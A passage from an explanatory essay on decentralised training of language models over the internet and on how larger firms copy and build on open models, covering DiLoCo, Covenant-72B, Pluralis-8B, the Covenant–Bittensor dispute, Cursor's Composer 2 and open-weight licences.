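Volunteers don't have Moonshot's processors, but plenty of hardware exists outside the largest data centres. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world had AI processors equivalent to about 15.7 million NVIDIA H100s at the end of 2025. The largest single site held less than 2% of them, and many of the others may stand idle for long periods. Decentralised training tries to use such machines together to train one model.

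### Why training needs constant exchange

When many machines train a model in the usual way, each holds a full copy of the weights and works on different text. At every step, each machine calculates a correction, called a gradient, with one number for every weight. The machines average their gradients and all apply the average, so the copies stay identical. Without this exchange, each copy would learn only from its own text, and the copies would soon become different models.

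Inside a data centre the exchange takes very little time, because the links between machines carry hundreds of gigabits a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculated what this would mean for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per number, and counting both the correction a machine sends and the average it receives, one update would take

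2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about 8 days. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, they would take some 5,000 years. To keep each exchange under ten minutes on the same connection, the model could have no more than about 600 million weights, fewer than half as many as GPT-2.

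Machines also fail. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 processors had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Conventional training stops when one machine drops out, and engineers restart it from a saved copy. That works for a company that can replace its own broken machines. In a public run that Avraham and colleagues organised in 2026, outside machines left 607 times in 40 days, so restarting after every departure would have used up much of the time.

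### Exchanging updates less often

The simplest remedy is to let each participant train alone for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind made this practical in *DiLoCo*. Each node, meaning a machine or a group of machines in one place, starts from the shared weights and trains on its own text for up to several hundred steps. The nodes then exchange only the changes in their weights, average them, update the shared weights and begin again. With eight nodes, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In Epoch AI's example, that reduction would cut 5,000 years to ten.

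The price is that the copies drift apart while they train alone, and averaging them recovers only part of what each has learnt. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that DiLoCo behaves predictably as models grow, so that developers can plan large runs from small ones. But results get worse as nodes join. From their tables, Epoch AI worked out that going from one node to eight costs as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes has the same effect, 10,000 nodes would divide it by

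1.5^(log₈ 10,000) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

A network of 10,000 nodes would then achieve about as much as 1,700 in a data centre. This extrapolates far beyond the eight nodes used in the measurement, and Epoch AI itself calls it naive. At 20 nodes, about as many as any large run of this kind has used, the same rule gives a loss by a factor of 1.8.

Google has since applied the method to its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed over the same links. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training. The links between Google's sites carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is 33 to 83 times a home connection. So reducing communication helps volunteers, but it also helps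 frontier labs join up data centres that are already better connected.

### Sending smaller updates

Developers can also reduce the data sent in each exchange. Quantisation rounds the numbers so that each takes 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of them, usually the largest.

In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues did both to train a model of the same name with 72 billion weights. They divided the model's tables into blocks of 4,096 weights and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits. A full update needs 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. The nodes also exchanged updates only after every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than ordinary training would have required. The same saving would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years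 to a little over one.

Permanently discarding 98% of the changes would ruin the model, so each node keeps a record of what it didn't send and adds it to the next round, a technique called error feedback. Small changes in the same direction add up over several rounds until they are large enough to send. This delays some of the information and requires each node to store a record as large as the model, which Covenant's software had to keep swapping in and out of the processors' memory.

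Covenant's nodes calculated for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were training 94.5% of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, the nodes calculated for 38 minutes (100 steps) and then paused for about eight minutes to exchange rounded updates, even though the model was only a seventh the size of Covenant's. Epoch AI judges the loss of quality modest in practice, because INTELLECT-1 scored about as well as a conventionally trained model from the same period that used similar compute.

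Neither remedy reduces the memory a participant needs, since every node still holds the whole model. Each Covenant node needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors, which together cost about $1,200 a day to rent in mid-2026, so few individuals could have afforded to join even though anyone was allowed to.

### Splitting the layers among machines

Someone with a single gaming computer can take part only if the model is split across machines. Text passes through a model's layers in order, so one machine can run the first few layers and send its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine that holds the next few. The corrections travel back along the same route.

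But the machines now have to communicate for every piece of text. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained, uses 5,120 numbers to represent each token. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, one group of layers would have to send 671 million bits to the next. That takes 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits a second, the slowest connection the developers accepted. A typical machine needed less than 0.3 seconds for the calculation itself, so it would have spent nearly all its time waiting for data.

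Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research solved this by designing the model so that the 5,120 numbers per token it passes between groups of layers can be reconstructed exactly from about 51. In the middle of the model, the median communication time was then 139 milliseconds, compared with 276 for calculation.

Larger models make this kind of splitting easier. Doubling how many numbers represent each token doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the calculation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. Some of this gain is lost if the larger model needs more groups of layers, because each passage of text must then move between machines more times.

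Splitting the model has its own drawbacks. The compression restricts the model, leaving it with 8.6 billion trainable weights, compared with about 12 billion in an ordinary model of the same shape. The slowest group of layers also limits the speed of the whole run. Several machines hold copies of each group, and these copies drift apart as DiLoCo's do. Pluralis had them average a twentieth of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged only once in 400 steps. Overall, the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a comparable run in a data centre.

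### The main runs

The table lists the largest and best-documented attempts, with Meta's Llama 2 70B for comparison. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested each model without worked examples.

| Model | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Machines at one time | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 nodes of eight H100s | 32.7% |
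| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved participants only | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 nodes of at least eight B200s | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | about 60 contributors' machines and 44 of Pluralis's own | – |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 0.001 trillion | 48 single A100s | – |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | one company's data centre | 65.6% |

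The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on computers from 30 independent providers across three continents. It reported that the processors were busy 83% of the time when the nodes spanned continents and 96% when they were all in the United States. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT 1 fp32* (2024) reports that the model scored 37.5% on MMLU in the company's own tests. The two smallest versions of Meta's original LLaMA scored 35.1% and 46.9% after training on the same amount of text. INTELLECT-1 scored below both on school mathematics, although they were 21 months older.

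Consilience, which Nous Research trained on its Psyche network, did worse than INTELLECT-1. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers and guessing would get about 25%. The model had learnt something, since it scored 56% on an easier science exam, but INTELLECT-1 scored 72% on the same exam with a quarter as many weights. The developers of both models chose who could take part in the training.

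Covenant-72B, which a company called Covenant AI trained on strangers' machines, was a large step up. It beat Llama 2 70B on two of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran and was behind on the other five, usually by a few points, after training on little more than half as much text. These scores show that the methods work at a useful size. But Llama 2 70B was more than two and a half years old by then, and it had been well behind OpenAI's models even when it was new. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, similarly called Covenant-72B a standard model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 (Clark 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

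Accounts differ on how many people took part. Clark gives about 20 participants, the download page for Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B* gives "20+", and *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre*, a report in the cryptocurrency newsletter Unchained, gives more than 70. The paper by Lidin and colleagues shows where these figures come from. The organisers used updates from at most 20 nodes in any round. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates and the organisers used 16.9 of them. Participants came and went, and at least 70 different network identities contributed over the whole run. The number of owners may have been higher, because identities can change hands, or lower, because one owner may have held several.

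Because Covenant accepted updates from strangers, it had to check their work. Its software, Gauntlet, tested a sample of the updates on a small amount of text and measured how much each one lowered the model's average penalty. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text. An update copied from another participant would help no more on the assigned text than on other text, and would receive a negative score. The highest-scoring nodes had their updates included in the average and earned cryptocurrency. A company training on its own machines doesn't need these checks or payments.

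### More volunteers than a run can use

Pluralis-8B, trained from 14 May to 23 June 2026, comes closest of these runs to home computers training a model together. More than half the outside machines used one of two high-end gaming cards. An earlier public run by Pluralis used over 1,700 consumer processors to train a model with 7.5 billion weights.

Over the 40 days, 612 people applied to contribute machines and 404 never got a place. The rest typically waited about six hours. Pluralis let in no more than 60 outside machines at once, because newcomers disturb the network and because extra copies of the same layers drift further apart. For the same reason, it didn't add machines to the last group of layers, even though that group was slowing down all the others. Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use, and that limit is a coordination cost.

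Pluralis also had to supply much of the computing power. It ran the first and last groups of layers entirely on its own machines and kept four machines in each group in between. The 24 machines at the two ends could each perform about 504 trillion FLOP a second. If the other 20 were of the same kind, Pluralis provided roughly 56% of the total computing power.

The training went almost as well as it would have in one place. The model's average penalty stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. Pluralis tracked the reference run for a little under half as many steps. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the penalty rose briefly and then recovered without intervention.

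Decentralised training doesn't necessarily produce open models, though. Pluralis wants to build networks in which each participant holds only some of the layers and nobody can assemble the full model, so that the contributors jointly own it and can earn money from it. If the plan works, richer firms couldn't take the model, but nobody else could download it either. In the 2026 run, Pluralis's own services still saved copies.

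Orion-100B has the most weights of any of these models, but its training was the least complete. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes how the company Macrocosmos split the model into 16 groups of layers, with three machines for each, spread over five American data centres. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. Cruz calls it a demonstration that the system works. At its speed of 9,000 tokens a second, matching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take almost four years.

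Cruz reports that training ran at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place. This figure seems to cover only the periods of training, which took up 82% of the time. The machines spent the rest synchronising their copies, and counting those pauses, the speed would be nearer 53%. Synchronising less often would reduce the time lost to pauses, and Cruz expects this not to harm the model. Orion's strongest advantage is the low price of taking part, since a participant needs one older processor at about $1.25 an hour rather than eight new ones at $50.

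### Whether scattered machines can catch up

Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs up to the end of 2025 at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and it would close after

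ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5 years

or around the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000. A thousandfold gap also implies a lag of about two and a half years by the formula used earlier for company budgets, which is close to the distance between Covenant-72B and Llama 2.

Epoch AI doesn't expect the growth to last that long, more because of the supply of computers than the network. It estimates that INTELLECT-1's methods could be scaled up much further. Rounding its updates to 4 bits and sending a quarter of them would cut the traffic eightfold, so the nodes could train a model eight times as large. That model would also need eight times as much text, so training it would take 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with calculation might increase the feasible compute another fourfold. Together these steps would allow a run of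 about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute of GPT-4's generation, though nobody has tested the whole combination at that size.

Somebody would still have to provide the machines. Covenant AI's network, the largest that Epoch AI found, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. Epoch AI looked at two other kinds of network to estimate how far such projects could grow. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A hundred days at that speed comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bitcoin miners have spent about $30 billion on equipment, which would pay for a data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Their machines can't train language models, so the figure only shows how much strangers will invest when the pay is good.

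From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute. Catching up with frontier runs in five years at current rates would require them to grow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times. Epoch AI says the fast growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, decentralised runs would reach even the higher limit after 2.8 years. By then the gap would have shrunk from 1,000 times to about 20, and it would widen again if frontier runs kept growing. Any loss from the communication methods would add to the gap.

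The runs of 2026 have fallen behind the trend. Epoch AI's figure for INTELLECT-1 equals 6 FLOP per weight per token, and the same rule gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B. That is within the range of the earlier runs, whereas 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B, which came later, used much less. One year is a short test, and a single well-funded project could change this, but the catch-up date looks more optimistic now than when Epoch AI calculated it.

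Clark thinks decentralised training matters even if it never reaches the frontier. Clark points out in *Import AI 439* that about five companies can afford a competitive training run, and that no university, government or independent group can. Pooling computers would give such groups a way to take part. It would also make training harder for governments to supervise, since they could no longer track it by watching a few large sites.

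### Work that spreads well

At its peak, Folding@home had more computing power than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, and it ran over the same internet that makes pretraining so difficult. Each volunteer's computer simulates a separate stretch of a protein's movement. It downloads a small job, calculates for hours and uploads a small result, without needing to exchange data with the other computers. If one volunteer switches off, the organisers give the job to somebody else. Benkler's conditions for sharing work among people also apply to sharing work among machines.

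Learning can sometimes work this way, as in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers started in 2018. It improves by playing against itself, following a method that DeepMind had published for its AlphaZero program. Volunteers' computers play the games, which are independent of one another and produce small files. A central server collects the files and trains the network, so the part of the work that needs constant communication stays in one place. DeepMind had reported AlphaZero's results at the end of 2017, and in 2019 Leela beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, in the final of a major computer championship.

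Reinforcement learning for language models now has a similar stage, in which the model generates answers. This takes most of the processor time, as it did for Olmo 3. A 10,000-token answer is perhaps 40 kilobytes, small enough to send over any home connection.

Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run up to that time. More than 800 nodes took part, and the machines that wrote answers supplied four times as much compute as the ones that trained on them. The machines writing answers didn't always have the latest weights. In training of this kind, they usually use a version two to five updates old, so they can keep writing while new weights are on their way. Prime Intellect also threw out groups of answers that had all scored the same, because a model can't learn from them which attempts to prefer.

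Each machine that generates answers still needs the whole model. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion weights, so a new version stored at 16 bits per weight takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits a second. The number of nodes also overstates how many people were involved, as it did for Covenant. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) lists 18 contributors of compute in its acknowledgements. The project began with QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba, so a company had already paid for pretraining, which is hard to distribute. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in one place.

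### The break between Covenant AI and Bittensor

Covenant AI had trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI work. The network consists of "subnets", each with its own task and team, and it divides newly created tokens among them. These payments, called emissions, attract owners of processors. Covenant-72B was Bittensor's best advertisement, and TAO rose by 90% in March 2026.

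On 9 April, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his reasons. Bittensor's selling point was that nobody controlled it, which Dare called a lie. Three people formally had to approve changes to the network, but he said that its co-founder Jacob Steeves decided alone in practice. Dare accused Steeves of cutting off emissions to Covenant's subnets, taking away the team's control of its discussion channels, shutting down its infrastructure, and timing token sales to put pressure on the company. TAO fell 15% within two hours.

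Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because they weren't running, and that this had lowered their emissions just as anyone else's sale would have. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he had later restored the ability. He said he didn't know what the infrastructure charge meant, and he didn't answer the broader claim that he controlled the network.

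Dare and Steeves agree that Steeves sold tokens, and Steeves says this reduced what Covenant's subnets received. They disagree on whether he was using a special power or only the influence of a large investor. For a team whose income depends on the token price, the difference may not matter much. Dare's larger charge had some support. According to whistleblowers' documents published on a website and reported by Unchained, 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled. The site appeared on the day of Dare's announcement, so it was probably part of the quarrel.

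Less than a year earlier, Dare and Steeves had co-authored the paper that introduced Gauntlet. A company can lose people in a dispute too, as Alibaba did, but it keeps its computers and its budget. Within a month of its largest model's success, Bittensor lost the team that had produced it, and Covenant lost the network that had paid its contributors. Contributors with no part in the dispute saw the currency they earned lose value in an evening. Networks that pay strangers don't have to ask people to work for nothing, as EleutherAI did, but somebody still has to set the terms of payment, and those terms become a source of conflict.

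Four days later, Steeves had Covenant's main subnet working again under the name Teutonic. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*, it started on 13 April from a model with 1 billion weights. Participants no longer train one model jointly. Each takes the current best model, trains it further alone by any method and on any data, and submits the result. If the new model predicts text measurably better, it replaces the current best, and everyone continues from there. This is similar to the nanoGPT speed contests, but with payment.

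The contest from 2 June to 10 August 2026 produced a model with 8.6 billion weights. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an MMLU score of 75.3%, eight points above Covenant-72B, and an average of 62.3% over 11 tests, compared with Covenant-72B's 57.6%. So the better model came from participants who exchanged only finished weights during training. Part of the improvement probably comes from better data. The participants could train on whatever they liked, including text written by stronger models, and Dendrite Holdings doesn't name the 12 datasets it used to judge their models.

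The contest wastes a lot of work, since only 203 of 2,163 challengers won and the network discarded the training behind the rest. It also can't produce a model larger than a single participant can train. In April, TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* anticipated a model with a trillion weights, more than a hundred times the size of the one that won in August.

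## How larger firms copy and extend open models

Volunteer collectives and paid networks usually publish what they build, and a company with many more processors can download it and build on it. Whether this copying problem keeps open projects behind depends on how quickly the company copies their work and how much it adds.

### When copying is enough to stay ahead

Suppose an open project improves by *r* points a month on some test. A firm needs *d* months to take up each improvement, and its unpublished work is worth a further *S* points. After *t* months the project has *r·t* points. The firm has *r*·(*t* − *d*) + *S*, because it is working from the project's results of *d* months ago. Subtracting one from the other gives

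firm's lead = S − r·d

so the open project leads only if *r·d* is larger than *S*. With *r* = 2, *d* = 3 and *S* = 8, the firm loses 6 points by being three months late with the public work and gains 8 from its private work. It leads by 2 points, or one month of the project's progress.

The formula leaves out the project's older achievements because the firm has already copied them, so the project's only advantage is its last *d* months of work. If copying took the firm five months instead of three, the project would lead by 2 points. If copying took one month, the firm would lead by 6.

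The formula depends on these assumptions:

1. The firm can use everything the project publishes, and its private methods help a new version as much as an old one.
2. The project has the benefit of its own improvements immediately. This is true of a single program that everybody works on together, but ten laboratories need time to read and apply each other's reports.
3. Copying doesn't slow the project down, for example by drawing away its contributors.
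4. *S* stays the same.

In reality a firm's secrets get out, and it has to find new ones. Suppose its private discoveries are worth *q* points a month, and open developers work out or copy each one *m* months later. Then *S* equals *q·m*, and the firm leads if *q·m* is larger than *r·d*. An *S* of 8 could mean that the firm makes discoveries worth 2 points a month and each stays secret for four months. The lead depends on how much each side's discoveries are worth and how long they stay exclusive.

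### Published savings

People on AI forums often argue that a closed lab can adopt whatever compute-saving methods open developers publish and train a larger model for the same money, so the gap between them stays the same.

The earlier formula linking a compute gap to a lag gives the same answer. Suppose a closed lab has ten times an open developer's compute, which implies a lag of about ten months. The open developer then publishes a method that halves the compute needed for a given result. Until the closed lab adopts the method, the effective compute gap is fivefold and the lag is about three months shorter. Once both use it, they benefit equally, so the gap returns to tenfold and the lag to about ten months.

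A published method for training more efficiently therefore narrows the gap until the closed lab copies it. The gap ends up no wider than before, and the open models still get better. The gap would shrink for good if performance had a ceiling that no amount of compute could raise, because cheaper training would let everyone reach it. It would also shrink for good if a saving mattered most to developers with poor hardware. DeepSeek's memory-saving methods, for example, are worth less to a company that can buy better chips.

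### Who profits from an invention

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that markets will fund too little research. An invention is expensive to make but almost free to pass on, so the inventor can't collect its full value from everyone who benefits. Inventions are also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge an idea until they know it, and by then they have it. A published model is an extreme case, because a company can try the weights on its own work for a month and then keep them without paying. By this reasoning, *r* will be lower than society would like. Arrow thought governments and other nonprofit bodies would have to fund much of the research.

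David Teece, a business economist, argued in 1986 that when copying is easy, the money tends to go to whoever owns the other things customers need, such as factories, sales staff or repair services. He called these complementary assets. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner, then lost the market to General Electric and other firms that already sold and serviced hospital equipment. For a language model, the equivalents are data centres, a popular product, and records of how people use that product. If Teece is right, *S* will be largest at firms that have these assets, whoever did the original research.

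Inventors keep publishing even when they lose out to firms that copy them. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation by users, spent much of his career on why, and in 2003 he and Georg von Krogh used open-source software as their main example. People who write a program because they need it are rewarded by using it, and they lose nothing when someone else copies it. Publishing also brings corrections and a reputation. Keller Jordan announced the Muon optimizer in a blog post without writing a formal paper, and OpenAI hired him at about the same time.

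Inventors keep rewards such as a reputation or a useful tool even when others copy their work, so these rewards can sustain *r* where the work is cheap and the inventors want to use the result. They don't cover the cost of a large pretraining run, so companies that publish large models also need a commercial motive.

### Methods that moved into companies' models

Companies that publish technical reports usually cite the methods they took from elsewhere, so a few of those methods can be traced. The table shows the time between a method's publication and the release of the company's model.

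| Method | Published | Company model | Delay | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | April 2021 | Google's PaLM | 12 months | a paper |
| Rotary position embeddings | April 2021 | Meta's LLaMA | 22 months | a paper, and weights for approved researchers |
| YaRN | August 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | 8 months | a paper and weights |
| YaRN | August 2023 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | 23 months | a report and weights |
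| Muon | October 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 9 months | papers, weights and improvements to the method |
| Muon | October 2024 | Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 19 months | a description |

Rotary position embeddings give a model information about the order of its tokens, which it otherwise lacks because it compares all the tokens of a passage at once. The method groups the numbers that represent a token into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by θ per position, the positions *m* and *n* of two tokens affect their comparison only through (*m* − *n*)θ, which is proportional to the distance between them. The rotation therefore has the same effect on the comparison of two words ten tokens apart wherever they are in the text. The method adds no weights to the model.

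Jianlin Su and his colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, invented rotary position embeddings. EleutherAI's volunteers tested the method, explained it in English and used it in GPT-J two months after Su's paper appeared. This is only partly a case of firms copying an open group, because the idea came from a company and the volunteers made it better known. Google's PaLM paper cites Su, and any influence from EleutherAI on PaLM is a guess.

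YaRN extends rotary embeddings to longer texts. If a model was trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, a passage of 100,000 produces angles outside its training range. Scaling down all the positions by the same factor keeps the angles within that range, but it blurs the difference between neighbouring tokens, which the fastest-turning pairs of dimensions encode. YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, fully scales the slow ones and partly scales those in between. Bowen Peng posted an early version on Reddit, then published the full method with co-authors from Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva.

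Companies were working on the same problem, so a company's method could resemble an open one without being copied from it. A hobbyist who posts as kaiokendev had worked out the simple squeezing method by June 2023. Meta's researchers, who had found it independently, published it the same month and mentioned the hobbyist's post in their paper.

OpenAI's use of YaRN is the most informative entry in the table because OpenAI discloses so little. It published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the accompanying report lists both rotary embeddings and YaRN. The company has published nothing comparable for GPT-5, which came out the same week.

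Muon shows the most exchange in both directions between open developers and larger firms. Moonshot scaled it up in early 2025. According to an explanation by the programmer mohakchugh, at that size it is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, the usual rule for updating weights. By the formula for lags, that doubling is worth about three months. The project page, *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), lists Moonshot among the method's users and links to the firm's report.

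Moonshot's engineers found that some of the model's weights grew too large in long training runs. They fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and published the fix. varunneal, who has set several records in the nanoGPT speed contests, found that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good at the contests' small scale. In October 2025 other researchers proposed a variant that shrinks a weight only when the update would make it larger, and varunneal used it to set a new record.

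Moonshot also extended Muon into a version called MuonClip. According to chizkidd (2026), Su, the inventor of rotary embeddings, was working at Moonshot when he wrote its account of why it chose Muon. Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5.

### Products built on others' weights

A published method saves a firm some research, but published weights also save it the pretraining run and the experiments behind it. The best-documented case of a firm building on published weights is Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the programming tool Cursor. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Anysphere released its Composer 2 model less than two months later, on 19 March.

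The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers compared several open models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. They continued pretraining it on a large body of text that was mostly code. Then they used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, running the model inside a copy of Cursor's product so that it trained with the same tools it would later use. The table gives the scores they measured, including those of Z.ai's GLM-5, the strongest other open model they tested.

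| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

These numbers give a rough idea of *S*. On CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work, the private training added 25 points and put Composer 2 nearly 19 points ahead of GLM-5. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it led GLM-5 by only 2 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual it led by about 7, but Moonshot and Z.ai report scores of 73.0 and 73.3 for their own models on that test, which would leave almost no lead. So Cursor's advantage was very large on the work its customers do and small elsewhere. Teece's theory would predict this, since what Cursor owned was a product and knowledge of how programmers use it.

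Cursor still did most of the final training. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by cozypet, reports that one of Cursor's developers said after the release that only about a quarter of the compute came from Moonshot's base model. If Moonshot followed the rule of thumb that experiments take 80% of research compute, Cursor also avoided experiments that used four times as much compute as the base run.

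Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't name Kimi, the Moonshot model it was built on. After an outside developer identified the model, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. This suggests that Moonshot earned something, but the statement didn't include the terms.

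Cursor also gave something back by publishing the training recipe in its report and releasing low-level code that speeds up training on NVIDIA's newest chips. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks the Kimi team by name. Cursor kept the improved weights private, so Moonshot and everyone else could read how Cursor gained its 25 points but couldn't build on the resulting model.

In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which used the same Kimi weights as before. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) gives Cursor's share of the compute as 85%, nearly six times the base model's. Moonshot had published the stronger Kimi K2.6 a month earlier, but Cursor would have had to repeat its extra training to switch. A firm with a large private advantage can therefore be slow to adopt new public work. In the formula, a larger *S* can lengthen *d*.

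Moonshot's weights helped Cursor compete until it could afford a base model of its own. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also announced that the company was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. In November, Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

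Most commercial users never become rivals of the developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the committees learnt from Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid the developers anything. They use the models for holiday rentals and food delivery, and any private improvements they make don't put them ahead of Alibaba at building models. Open developers still miss out on revenue from these users, which is Arrow's problem.

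### Licences and delayed release

An open developer can try to limit copying through the licence, which sets the terms for using the model. Most open-weight models have permissive licences borrowed from software, which let a company adapt the model and keep the result closed. Meta's Llama 2 licence of July 2023 was stricter. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask Meta for permission, and Meta could refuse.

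Llama 2's license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. This clause was well suited to restricting Google and ByteDance, which compete with Meta for advertising. It did much less to restrict frontier labs such as OpenAI, which was probably free to use Llama 2 because ChatGPT had around 100 million weekly users in 2023. The clause also covered only the model itself, so Google's engineers could still use any method in Meta's paper.

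Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but Cursor's interface said only "Composer 2". In late 2025 Anysphere had announced revenue of more than $1 billion a year, over four times the licence's revenue limit. Moonshot called the partnership authorised, so a separate agreement may have replaced the published terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that Chinese developers have since issued stricter licences that make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements.

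Share-alike licences, which programmers call copyleft, go furthest. They let anyone use and change the work, but anyone who distributes a changed version must do so on the same terms. In the formula, a firm can then keep *S* private only as long as it doesn't distribute the product. The drawback is that a firm may choose a different base model. Cursor compared several open models before picking Kimi K2.5, and it could have rejected one that required it to publish Composer 2.

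A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). That adds 12 days, or 0.4 months, to every copier's *d*. At 2 points a month, the delay would reduce the firm's lead in the worked example by 0.8 points, from 2 to 1.2. It probably matters more commercially, since Moonshot was the only company selling its newest model for those 12 days.

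In a partial release, a developer permanently holds back some of its work. It can publish the weights without the data and training code, or publish its small models and keep the largest closed, as Alibaba has done. Rivals then have less to copy, but the volunteers and other open companies whose work would have raised *r* also have less to build on.

### Stockfish and ChessBase

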